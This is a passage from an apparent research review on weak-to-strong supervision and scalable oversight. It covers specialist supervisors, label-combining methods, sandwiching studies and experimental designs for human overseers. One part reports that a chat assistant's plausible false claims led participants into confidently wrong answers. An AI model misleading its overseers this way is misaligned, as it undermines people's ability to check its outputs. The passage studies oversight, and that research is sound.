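Each of the three experts from the rotation scores 90 in its own domain and 60 and 45 in the other two, for an average of 65. If each expert labels only its own domain, the team scores 90 in every domain. With a strong ceiling of 80, the team's gap profile is (−10, −10, −10), which is no longer uneven. A researcher who wants an uneven gap can leave one expert out. Without the programming expert, the best programming labels come from the legal expert, which scores 60 there, and the profile becomes (−10, −10, 20).

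These figures assume that someone assigns every item to the right expert, which is easy when the domains are known. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists trained from one model with 30 billion parameters. Each leads only in its own domain and teaches the student only that domain. (They are a contrast case, since none is a weaker model than the student.) Ansh's rule allows assignment by domain, because a question's domain doesn't reveal its answer. Assignment by domain is therefore a sensible baseline for any cleverer method.

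Assigning each item to the supervisor who specializes in its domain stops working when an item belongs to two domains, like a program that calculates drug doses, or when nobody knows in advance which supervisor is the expert. The researcher then has to work out from the labels which supervisor to trust.

### Why a majority vote can fail

The obvious solution is to take the supervisors' most common answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states the classical conditions for this to work: each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. With enough voters, the majority is then almost certain to be right. Specialists can easily violate the first condition, because they may be wrong more often than right outside their own fields.

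Suppose the three experts vote on medical questions with four options, and a random draw settles ties. The medical expert is right 90% of the time. The accuracy of the vote depends on the other two.

| The other two supervisors | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 60% and 45% accurate, with independent errors | 78% |
| Guess at random | 52% |
| Always give the same answer as each other, and are right 25% of the time | 25% |

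Even in the top row, voting turns a 10-point lead over the strong ceiling into a 2-point deficit. In the bottom row, the expert has no influence. Language models may plausibly share errors in this way because they learn from similar text. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that a majority vote can systematically lock in wrong answers when models' errors are highly correlated. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes the same problem for repeated attempts by one model, where the correct solution may appear in only a minority of attempts.

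Voting does well in other conditions. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses a simple vote to combine text labels from 11 language models, and cites studies in which voting beat more complicated methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. It recommends equal weights unless skills vary dramatically, as they do by design in a team of specialists.

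Unequal weights are the natural remedy. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the best weight for a supervisor with accuracy p on four-option questions is

weight = log(3p / (1 − p))

In medicine, the three weights are 3.3, 1.5 and 0.9. The medical expert outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always follows it and is right 90% of the time. But the weights have to change with the domain. Each expert is 65% accurate over all three domains, so a method that gives each supervisor a single weight would weight them equally, which is the same as the plain vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways of combining models that take account of differences and correlations between them. These methods beat the standard ones on several benchmarks and in a healthcare setting, but for the same reason, someone using them with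 specialists would probably need to apply them to each domain separately.

Averaging the supervisors' probabilities can also solve the problem if each supervisor is unsure outside its field. If the medical expert gives the right option a probability of 0.9 and the other two give every option 0.25, the average is 0.47 for the right option and 0.18 for each of the others, so the expert decides. A supervisor that can't identify the answer but can rule out some options would also help. If the other two are confident and wrong, though, averaging fails just as voting does.

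### Letting the student choose its teacher

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi propose a method that doesn't require anyone to know which specialist suits an item. They borrow from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network sends each input to one of several submodels. A routing network usually learns from correct answers, but Liu and Alahi don't have those, so they use the student's current answer instead.

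1. The student trains on labels from a generalist supervisor, as in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment.
2. The student predicts an answer for every item.
3. A group of specialists labels every item, and each item is assigned to the specialist that fits the student's prediction best.
4. A filter removes doubtful labels.
5. The student trains on the labels that remain. The process then returns to step 2 with a larger group of narrower specialists.

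The rule for step 3 is

assigned specialist = the z with the highest p(z | x) · p(ŷ | x, z)

Here x is the item and ŷ is the student's prediction. p(z | x) is the probability that the item belongs to specialist z's domain. It can come from a domain classifier or be the same for all specialists. p(ŷ | x, z) is the probability that specialist z assigns to the student's prediction.

The student then learns the specialist's label, which may differ from its own prediction. For example, a student that recognizes a dog in a photograph but predicts the wrong breed might still send the photograph to the dog specialist and learn the right breed. This requires the dog specialist to give the student's predicted breed a higher probability than any other specialist does.

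To filter the labels, Liu and Alahi also train local students, each under one specialist. They keep a label only if the specialist agrees with its local student and the local student agrees with the main student. In the experiments, two models counted as agreeing if they matched within the top three classes.

The supervisors were AlexNet image encoders and the student was a DINOv2 vision transformer, each with a linear classifier on top. Liu and Alahi divided ImageNet's 1,000 photo categories among 2, 4 and then 8 specialists, with 125 categories each in the eight-specialist setup. The student trained on 40,000 images and was tested on another 10,000. With eight specialists and the filter, it beat the single-teacher baseline by more than 15% in PGR, whether the labels were plain categories or probabilities.

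Liu and Alahi also compared their rule with an oracle that always picks the specialist responsible for the correct category. The accuracy of the oracle's labels rose by over 5 points each time the number of specialists doubled, and the accuracy of the labels the student chose rose about two-thirds as much. They note that the rise had not levelled off at eight specialists and suggest that more specialists could help.

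But part of that rise comes from the way they divided ImageNet. A specialist trained on 125 categories will hardly ever predict one of the other 875, so assigning a photograph to the right specialist already eliminates most of the wrong answers. With 1,000 specialists, each trained on a single category, the oracle would be right every time, even though each specialist would give the same answer for every photograph. Choosing the specialist would then be the same as classifying the photograph, and the student would have to do it.

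The other test bed, DomainNet, avoids this problem. It contains pictures in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. Liu and Alahi trained one specialist for each style, after an intermediate level of two specialists that each covered three styles. A picture's style doesn't determine what it shows, so choosing the right specialist doesn't reveal the label. The method still beat the baseline in PGR, by 17% with plain labels and 14% with probabilities. Much of the improvement came from going from two specialists to six, especially with the filter on.

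This is good evidence that several specialists together supervise better than one generalist. It is less informative about strictly uneven gaps, because Liu and Alahi assume that no specialist comes close to the student's capability. They tested only image recognition and note that the results may not carry over to language or reward modelling.

### When the student rejects the right teacher

The rule in step 3 favours whichever specialist agrees with the student. That's reasonable when the student is right, but when the student is wrong, the specialist that could correct it is the one that disagrees.

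Suppose the student gives a wrong answer, B, to a medical question. The medical expert gives B a probability of only 0.05, but the legal expert makes the same mistake and gives it 0.6. If all domains count as equally likely, the question goes to the legal expert, whose label confirms the error. A domain classifier can prevent this if it is confident enough. If it gives medicine a probability of 0.9 and law 0.05, multiplying these by the experts' probabilities for B gives 0.045 and 0.03, so the medical expert gets the question. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the products are 0.04 and 0.06, and the legal expert gets it.

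We can calculate the effect on a whole set of labels in a simple case where the student starts with 70% accuracy in medicine. We also assume that its errors and those of the three experts are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The domain is unknown, and each expert names one answer. The student picks at random from the experts that agree with it, or from all three if none does.

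| How the label is chosen | Labels correct where the student is right | Labels correct where the student is wrong | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| The student picks an expert that agrees with it | 98% | 50% | 83% |
| The medical expert labels everything | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The student's choices yield better labels than the vote overall, but all of the improvement is on questions the student could already answer. On the questions where it needs correcting, the labels it chooses are right half the time, which is much worse than the vote. Judging the method by average label accuracy, as in the comparison with the oracle, would therefore hide its main weakness. If the student's errors overlap with those of the non-experts, which is likely for language models, its chosen labels on these questions would be right less than half the time.

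The filter can make matters worse because it keeps a correction that conflicts with the main student's answer only if the local student has learned it and the main student rates it as at least plausible. A local student can learn a rule that appears in many labels but may miss an isolated fact, and the filter then discards that label as noise. Agreement between models is also a doubtful sign that a label is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small language models on 198 graduate-level science problems and found that a majority vote over repeated answers hurt on 57% of the problems for one family and 66% for the other. Those votes came from a single model answering many times, so specialists with different training might do better.

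*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with a version of co-supervised learning, in which the student chooses its own teachers. The supervisors labelled data from sources they had not trained on, such as a new hospital. In the test on wildlife camera photographs, seven supervisors, each trained on different camera locations, averaged 53.8% accuracy. A student trained on the plain average of their labels reached 55.2%, while one that chose its own teachers reached only 47.4%.

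However, on the other two datasets, choosing was slightly better than averaging. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no change of source, co-supervised learning had the highest PGR (0.70) of the methods they tried. They adapted the method to their setting, and their description doesn't mention the filter. The wildlife result fits the suspicion that students reject teachers who would correct them, but it could have other causes.

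A researcher could test this directly by storing the student's predictions before each round of assignment, then counting how often the assigned label is right on the items the student got wrong. She could compare the result with majority vote and with assignment by domain. The correct answers are used only for scoring, so the test doesn't interfere with the experiment.

### One weight for each supervisor

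Jeon and colleagues designed a method, RAVEN, for supervisors that have to label unfamiliar data. They give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine. The usual procedure can fail in such cases. When they used it to train a student on AlexNet's labels for artificially degraded photographs, the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of 19 types of degradation.

In RAVEN, the student trains on a mixture of labels from M weak models:

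label for x = θ₁g₁(x) + θ₂g₂(x) + … + θ_M g_M(x)

Each g is a weak model's list of probabilities, and the weights θ add up to 1. At first, the weights are equal and the student trains only on easy items, those on which all the weak models agree. It then trains on all items, and each training step also adjusts the weights to bring the mixture closer to the student's predictions.

For a fixed student, that difference is a weighted average of the individual weak models' disagreements with the student. Training therefore shifts weight towards the weak model that agrees most with the student. So RAVEN also selects teachers based on the student's predictions, although it uses one set of weights for the whole dataset instead of selecting a teacher for each item. The easy items are meant to make the student's predictions reliable before they affect the weights.

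On three datasets of images from unfamiliar sources (wildlife photographs, tissue samples and satellite pictures), the AlexNet supervisors averaged 45.6% accuracy. A DINO student reached 46.8% with one supervisor, 49.7% with an equal mixture of three, and 52.0% with RAVEN. PGR was 0.16 with RAVEN and 0.10 with the equal mixture. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement, which is correct as a ratio, but RAVEN still closed less than a fifth of the gap. They also aligned a language model to preferences about harmlessness, using supervisors trained on preferences about helpfulness, and PGR rose from 0.41 with the equal mixture to 0.59 with RAVEN.

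In most runs, the best weak model ended up with the largest weight, although the student was never given ground-truth labels. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the average prediction of the weak models resembles that of the best one. The student first learns the average, so it agrees most with the best model and then gives that model more weight. This assumption may well be false for a team of specialists. If two of three supervisors make the same mistakes about medicine, the average resembles their predictions, and the weight moves away from the medical specialist.

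Their results contain a hint of this. The supervisors' accuracies were further apart in the runs where RAVEN failed to find the best weak model than in the runs where it succeeded. On tissue samples, for example, the standard deviation was 6.9 points in the failures and 3.4 in the successes. If that holds in general, the method is least reliable when choosing the right supervisor matters most.

A single weight per supervisor also suits specialists poorly, as the three experts with equal averages showed. When Jeon and colleagues gave each supervisor a separate weight for every item, accuracy was 50.1%, barely above that of the equal mixture. They suggest that so many weights are hard to optimise. They also tried setting the weights with a small network, which did about as well as fixed weights, but their supervisors had no specialties for it to learn. A compromise would be one weight for each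 supervisor in each domain, which is only nine weights for three supervisors and three domains.

### Do random seeds stand in for different backgrounds?

The weak models in RAVEN's main experiments had the same architecture and training data, and differed mainly in their random seeds. Jeon and colleagues meant these differences to represent "human annotators with diverse backgrounds". The models' accuracies were within about two points of each other on familiar data but varied more on unfamiliar data, where different models did best on photographs from different cameras.

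So the seeds did produce some unevenness, but unlike the unevenness in human expertise, it can't be predicted. A doctor knows more about medicine than a lawyer because she studied it, so anyone who knows their professions can predict which of them to ask. Nobody can predict which seed will give the best results on a given camera, and the researcher can't decide in advance what a model will be best at. In their list of limitations, Jeon and colleagues doubt that seeds can capture the diversity of human annotators, particularly in fields that depend on expertise.

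They therefore repeated the image experiments with supervisors that differed more from each other. In one variant, the weak models were an AlexNet, a ResNet18 and a SqueezeNet trained on the same data. In the other, they were all AlexNets, but each was trained on images from different cameras, hospitals or periods. The table gives the average PGR over the three datasets.

| What differs between the supervisors | Equal mixture | Co-supervised learning | RAVEN |
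|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Training data | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

RAVEN has the highest average in both rows, but most of its advantage comes from the satellite pictures. Its PGR on them was 0.14 with different architectures, while no other method exceeded 0.02. On the wildlife photographs, a Bayesian method for combining supervisors did slightly better than RAVEN with different architectures and equally well with different training data.

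The comparison with supervisors that differ only by random seed is more informative. With five to seven such AlexNets, RAVEN's PGR was 0.19. With the same number of AlexNets trained on different sources, it was 0.10, and the student was also less accurate (51% instead of 54%), although its supervisors were slightly more accurate on average. Experiments with seeds may therefore overstate how well the method would work with people who learned different things, but this is only an indication because the two sets of runs also differ in other ways.

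Neither variant tests specialists in their own field. The labelled images deliberately come from sources unfamiliar to every supervisor, so a model trained on one hospital's tissue samples labels samples from another hospital. The experiment tests which supervisor adapts best. An experiment with uneven gaps would also have to include images from each supervisor's own hospital.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak language models using AdaBoost, which trains each new model with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. A student trained on the combined labels did better than one trained on a single expert's labels. But the ensemble alone was about as good as its student, so the strong model added little to what the weak ones achieved together. Boosting also makes the supervisors differ in which examples they find hard, and these differences don't necessarily match differences in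 domain.

### A supervisor's worth to a particular student

All these methods look for the most accurate supervisor. Li and Cai argue that the choice should depend instead on the size of the errors absorbed by the student, which doesn't absorb all of its supervisor's errors.

They analyse a student that can represent only some patterns in the data and learns by minimising squared error. In the simplest case, it reproduces exactly the part of its labels that it can represent and ignores the rest (in mathematical terms, it projects the labels onto a subspace). The supervisor's error then splits into a part e_in that the student can represent and a part e_out that it can't:

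supervisor's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = A + ‖e_in‖²

A is the student's error after training on correct labels, which comes from the part of the right answer that it can't represent. The student therefore beats its supervisor whenever ‖e_out‖² is larger than A. With m supervisors and weights that add up to 1, the formula becomes

student's error = A + ‖w₁e₁,in + w₂e₂,in + … + w_m e_m,in‖²

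This explains the example from the first section, in which two supervisors with errors of 8 and 2, averaging 5, produce a student error of either 3 or 6. A is 2. In case F, the student can represent the smaller error but not the larger one. In case I, it can represent only the larger one.

| | Supervisor's error | Student's error, case F | Student's error, case I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate supervisor | 8 | 2 | 10 |
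| More accurate supervisor | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 6 |

In case F, the less accurate supervisor is the better teacher. The standard way of combining forecasts minimises the error of the combination itself. Here it would give the less accurate supervisor a weight of only 0.2, and the student's error would be 3.28. Using that supervisor alone would reduce the student's error to 2. Li and Cai prove that standard weights can be worse than the best ones by any factor, measured by the error above A.

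In a team of specialists, a supervisor's low accuracy outside its field is therefore not necessarily harmful. On programming tasks, a medical expert that makes random mistakes could be a better supervisor than a somewhat more accurate legal expert that makes the same plausible mistake every time.

You can't tell from the labels which errors the student will absorb. Li and Cai construct two worlds to show this. Each item consists of three coin flips, u, z and v, each either 1 or −1. In both worlds, one supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the other answers −2u + z − v. But the right answer is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

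The student can represent u and z but not v. If the first supervisor's labels have weight w, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. Its error is lowest when 4w − 2 equals the coefficient of u in the right answer, which requires a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. The items and both supervisors' answers are identical in the two worlds, so unlabelled data cannot show which weight is right. Choosing the wrong one adds 1 to the student's error. Equal weights add 0.25 in either world, and no method without correct labels can guarantee less.

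RAVEN and co-supervised learning work without correct labels, so this result applies to them in general. They succeed when something connects the student's predictions to the correct answers. A pretrained language model may have learned enough about a question to provide that connection, unlike Li and Cai's student, which has no such information about the answers. But Liu and Alahi's image students began with a new classifier on top of their pretrained encoder, so they first learned to predict the categories entirely from the generalist's labels.

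### What a few correct labels add

A small number of correct labels can resolve an ambiguity that remains in the unlabelled data. In the coin-flip example, the researcher multiplies each correct label by u and averages the products. The average is close to ½ in one world and −½ in the other. With 16 correct labels, the sign of the average would identify the right world more than 95% of the time.

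More generally, the researcher only needs to learn how the candidate students' predictions relate to the right answer. With m supervisors, that means estimating at most m − 1 numbers, however complex the student is. Li and Cai show that the extra error from imperfect weights shrinks roughly in proportion to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of correct labels. A team of nine specialists, for example, would need enough labels to estimate up to eight numbers.

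According to Li and Cai, weak supervisors are useful when correct labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task, as long as some combination of the supervisors captures most of the right answer. With enough correct labels, training the student on those labels alone would be simpler.

These results assume squared error and the same linear learner for every supervisor's labels. A simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder is linear, but the image experiments trained theirs with a different loss. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model is not linear, so the formulas don't apply to it directly. Li and Cai tested their theory only on simulated data. In one simulation, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had more structure. How far accuracy differs from value to the student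 in real models is still unknown, but the possible discrepancy is a reason to measure what each specialist's student learns as well as how accurate the specialist is.

Other recent work tries to judge a supervisor's reliability item by item. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes estimating, before the student trains, when to trust a single weak teacher, as an alternative to using several teachers. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the more reliable labels from a noisy set for biological reasoning. Both ideas would suit an uneven supervisor, whose reliability depends largely on the domain. Li and Cai's two worlds are a reason to check such estimates against at least some correct answers.

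Using correct labels to weight the supervisors bends Ansh's rule, since the student benefits from them indirectly. It can still be a fair model of human oversight, because people eventually learn the truth about some cases, such as whether a patient recovered or a program crashed. The researcher should fix the number of correct labels in advance, report it with the results, and give the same number to every method she compares.

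She should also draw a set number of items to label from each domain, because the best weights differ between domains and a random sample can miss a rare domain. If 1% of the items are programming questions, a random sample of 100 will include none in 37% of cases. The weights for programming would then depend on how the supervisors performed in medicine and law.

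## People as supervisors on mixed tasks

Researchers who use people as supervisors don't have to create an uneven gap, because almost any group of professionals already includes specialists. But researchers can't adjust a person's abilities the way they can adjust a small model's training. They have to measure those abilities, and may find that a doctor is no better than a strong model even in medicine.

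The best-known experiments with human supervisors followed the sandwiching design, which divides people only into experts and non-experts. They didn't measure people's strengths by domain.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching, in which a less capable group of people tries to supervise a model as well as a more capable group would. The model's ability at the task lies between those of the two groups. One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other. Their abilities are very uneven. Those fluent in French, for example, can judge whether the French reads well but not whether it matches the English. In the design, however, they count only as the less capable group.

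In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version of the idea, which had not yet been tested. Participants could talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The MMLU questions come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The QuALITY questions are about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The researchers hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, which pays at least $20 an hour, and assigned five to each set. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone.

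| | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result alone. Bowman and colleagues took this as evidence that researchers can study scalable oversight with existing models. They did not claim that chatting with a model is a good enough way to oversee more capable systems. Participants sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence after accepting plausible false claims from the model. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. That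 feedback helped them notice which methods worked, and they learned to trust the model's facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

An unplanned uneven gap probably explains much of the MMLU result. People alone and the model alone had the same accuracy, 57.2%. If they had known the same things, neither could have helped the other much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

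A rough calculation shows that this would be enough to produce roughly the observed score of 75.4%. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know 42.9% of the answers. If they take the model's answer to all the other questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they score 75.6%. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably does worse on questions that people also find hard, and people don't always realise what they don't know. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, well below the observed 77%. Participants there used the model to find relevant passages, which they could check against the story.

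Recchia and colleagues' own evidence for the strategy is weaker. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages to the model before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second dataset showed the same pattern. But hard questions could cause both longer conversations and wrong answers. Their main worry, which doesn't depend on this evidence, is that if people help only by knowing things the model doesn't, the benefit will shrink as models learn more.

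### What sandwiching leaves out

Sandwiching treats all participants as equally inexpert, so the published results are averages over people and subjects. A random sample of 100 questions from MMLU's 57 subjects includes fewer than two per subject on average, far too few to show that one participant was good at law and another at biology.

Combining four people's answers by vote raised their accuracy on MMLU from 57% to 66%, which hints that they knew different things. On QuALITY, where everyone lacked the time to read the story, voting raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

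Bowman and colleagues also dropped the most capable supervisor in each group from their results, because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide. Each of the two did far better alone than the other four in their group (84% against an average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. The researchers acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help. An experiment on uneven gaps would keep these participants and find out which subjects their lead came from.

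Some later work has replaced the non-expert with a handicapped model, which removes the natural unevenness of people. *Confirmation bias* describes two larger studies with people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the roles of sandwiching to a more open-ended task, in which a model writes the requirements for a software product. The non-expert is a user who can't fully specify what he wants or reliably check the result. An expert judges how closely the document matches the user's intent. This gap is also uneven, because the user knows less about software than the model but more about what the product is for.

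*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that no frontier lab has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

### Measuring a person's profile

Before people label anything for a student model, the researcher needs to test each person in each domain. Job titles are a poor substitute. Recchia and colleagues asked the 116 participants in their second study whether they had professional experience in medicine or law, and 16 said yes for medicine and 10 for law. But medical and law students counted as experienced, and a psychiatrist would have given the same answer as a surgeon, even though the medical questions were about surgery.

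They adjusted their main analysis for these answers and found no significant effect of experience. But the adjustment treated medical experience as equally helpful on every question, including those on contract law and on Lojban, an invented language. The other questions would have diluted any advantage that a doctor had only in medicine. To detect it, the analysis would need to estimate the effect of medical experience on medical questions separately.

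The pretest should use items from the same pool as the labelling task, without repeating any. It can't measure one person's accuracy very precisely. With 50 items and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points, so an apparent lead of 5 points over the model could easily be chance. The researcher can either look for people with large leads or average the scores within a profession.

She also needs to measure the student's strong ceiling on the same items that people label. Comparing a doctor's score with the model's published score on a different medical test would mix differences in ability with differences between the tests. With both sets of answers, she can sort the items into the four groups and see how much complementary knowledge people have.

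A supervisor's confidence matters because a person outside her field may know that she is guessing. A lawyer who gives each of four options in a medical question a probability of 25% provides no information, but also no error for the student to imitate, whereas a confident wrong answer does harm. Bowman and colleagues recorded confidence on a five-step scale from 25% to 100%, and Recchia and colleagues used a slider. Either method would provide probabilities for training the student.

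People should record their confidence before they see any output from a model, because confidence recorded only at the end would mostly reflect how persuasive the model was. In the MMLU experiment, access to the assistant raised average confidence from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every participant labels items both inside and outside her field. The researcher can then compare each person with herself, so differences in speed or care between people don't affect the comparison. Using at least two professions also cancels out differences in difficulty between the domains, as rotating the small experts does.

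Suppose that doctors and lawyers label the same medical and legal questions, with four options each.

| Source of the labels | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Lawyers | 45% | 80% | 62.5% |
| Half from each, chosen at random | 65% | 70% | 67.5% |

Doctors score 25 points higher inside their field than outside it, and lawyers score 35 points higher. The two figures differ because the legal questions are 5 points easier, which narrows the gap for doctors and widens it for lawyers. Averaging the figures cancels this difference and gives 30 points as the effect of expertise. A researcher who tested only doctors would have underestimated the effect and had no way to know it.

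The experiment then continues as it does with small models. One student trains on the doctors' labels for both domains, and another trains on the lawyers'. If the strong ceiling is 75% in both domains, the doctors' gap profile is (−10, 15) and the lawyers' is (30, −5), so each group outperforms the ceiling in one domain.

The last row of the table is a control. People can't be trained to be 67.5% accurate at everything, but the researcher can choose at random, for each question, whether to use the doctor's label or the lawyer's. The mixed labels have a nearly uniform gap profile, (10, 5), and their accuracy equals the average of the two uneven sets. She compares a student trained on the mixed labels with the average of the other two students. This requires no extra labelling if both professions have labelled all the training questions.

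This control is imperfect because a misconception about medicine that only the lawyers share appears half as often in the mixed labels, so the student is less likely to learn it. The researcher could check for this by using random errors at the same accuracy, as with small experts.

Researchers should also mix the order of the questions, so that people aren't always tired when they reach the unfamiliar domain. They should tell people that they may guess outside their field, and give everyone the same time for each question. Otherwise a lawyer may skip the medical questions, and the researchers would measure how willing she is to guess instead of how much she knows.

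### People who know what the AI answered

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor normally labels items without seeing the student's answers, but real overseers can often see or guess what a model has proposed. The two studies by Recchia and colleagues tested this situation, mostly with people answering questions outside their expertise. The questions had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers chose them so that the model's answer was right 75% of the time, but told participants only that it was right most of the time.

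In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, before and after talking to a GPT-3.5 model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half the participants also read an argument for each of the two answers. Overall, the arguments made no significant difference. They did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

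The second study gave people much more opportunity to find the truth. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, revised the probability, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI output.

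| Information available | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 73% | 12 points |
| Web search and GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Web search, GPT-4's answer and suggested questions | 73% | 6 points |

The suggested questions did not help, and experts judged only about 40% of them likely to be useful. More surprisingly, GPT-4's answer didn't seem to help either. If the web researchers and GPT-4 had made independent errors, at least one of the two would have been right on 93% of the questions. People who had both sources answered 74% correctly, about what they would have scored by copying GPT-4 every time.

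People's scores also varied less with AI. Of the ten who worked without it, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have pulled people towards the model's accuracy, whether they were good or bad at research. This is uncertain, because the group of ten was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

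Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, in which they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Another possible explanation is that the web is misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. If so, people who had never seen its answer would also have become more confident in the wrong option on those questions.

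These studies can't show whether expertise protects people, since few participants were experts and the analysis didn't look at how those experts did in their own field. Some indirect evidence suggests that it does. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but where people were better than the AI system, the combination tended to beat both.

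The crossed design can test this. Each participant labels an item, sees the student's answer and labels the item again. The researcher compares how often people give up a correct label inside and outside their field, and can also train one student on the first labels and another on the second. The second labels may well be more accurate outside people's fields, where deferring to a better model helps. But if doctors also defer in medicine, the labels lose the knowledge that only the doctors had.

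### Cost, sample size and AI tools

Human labels are expensive when people have to look things up. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question in the second study, so the 106 participants cost about $90,000 before bonuses. They produced 5,088 final judgements, roughly as many as a student could train on for one task in Goel and colleagues' experiments. But these judgements covered only 48 questions, and a student needs labels for many more.

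The crossed design therefore needs two sets of items. Everyone answers a small shared set, which measures their performance. A larger set, divided among the members of each profession, trains the students.

Suppose that 15 doctors and 15 lawyers take part. Each person answers 50 shared questions in each domain, and each profession as a group labels the same 2,000 training questions, for a total of 7,000 labels. If a label takes three minutes and participants earn $100 an hour, the labels cost $35,000 and each person works for nearly 12 hours. Because this pays for only a modest training set, researchers should probably run a cheaper experiment with small models first to learn which comparisons are worth making.

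Thirty people are enough to measure a large effect of expertise. If each person answers 50 questions per domain with about 70% accuracy, chance alone gives the difference between their scores in the two domains a standard error of 9 points. If the true differences also vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average difference over 30 people has a standard error of about 3 points. An effect of 30 points would then be obvious, but an effect of 5 points could be missed.

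Comparing separate groups takes more people. Recchia and colleagues calculated that they needed 106 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points between their two groups. Bowman and colleagues had four people per task in their final results, so they could detect only large effects.

More participants don't make the students' results more reliable, though. If all the doctors' labels go into one training set, the researcher still has only one student trained on them, and its score depends partly on the random seed and on which doctors took part. She should train several students, each on the labels of a different random selection of doctors.

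Participants may also use AI tools without permission, which would do more damage here than in most surveys. People are most tempted to ask a chatbot about questions outside their field, so their scores would rise in the domains where they are supposed to be weak, and the gap would look more uniform than it is. Worse, the labels in those domains would come from a strong model, so the experiment would no longer test weak supervision.

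Recchia and colleagues told participants not to use generative AI and had them record their screens. These precautions are a sensible minimum, but participants can still consult a phone, and search engines now often show AI-written answers above their results. Supervised sessions without internet access are safer if the task doesn't require research. If it does require research, the researcher can save the pages that participants visit and ask them to report any AI text they read.

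The researcher can also compare participants' mistakes with those of popular chatbots. If a lawyer's medical errors match one chatbot's wrong answers far more often than other lawyers' errors do, the lawyer probably used that chatbot. The researcher should also check who is doing the work, because a participant's pretest doesn't measure a substitute's ability. In the second study, which allowed substitutes, at least one participant passed the task on to someone else.

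### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

The crossed design assumes that each question belongs to one field. Some questions span several, so no single person can answer them. A patient's symptoms might come from the heart, the lungs, the nerves or a tumour. A cardiologist may not know the cause but may be able to rule out the heart. Her answer is a complementary label, which names an option known to be wrong.

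Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy with such labels. Each question has K options, with one specialist for each. Sending the question to the right specialist would require knowing the answer, so the researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether that person's option is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary label.

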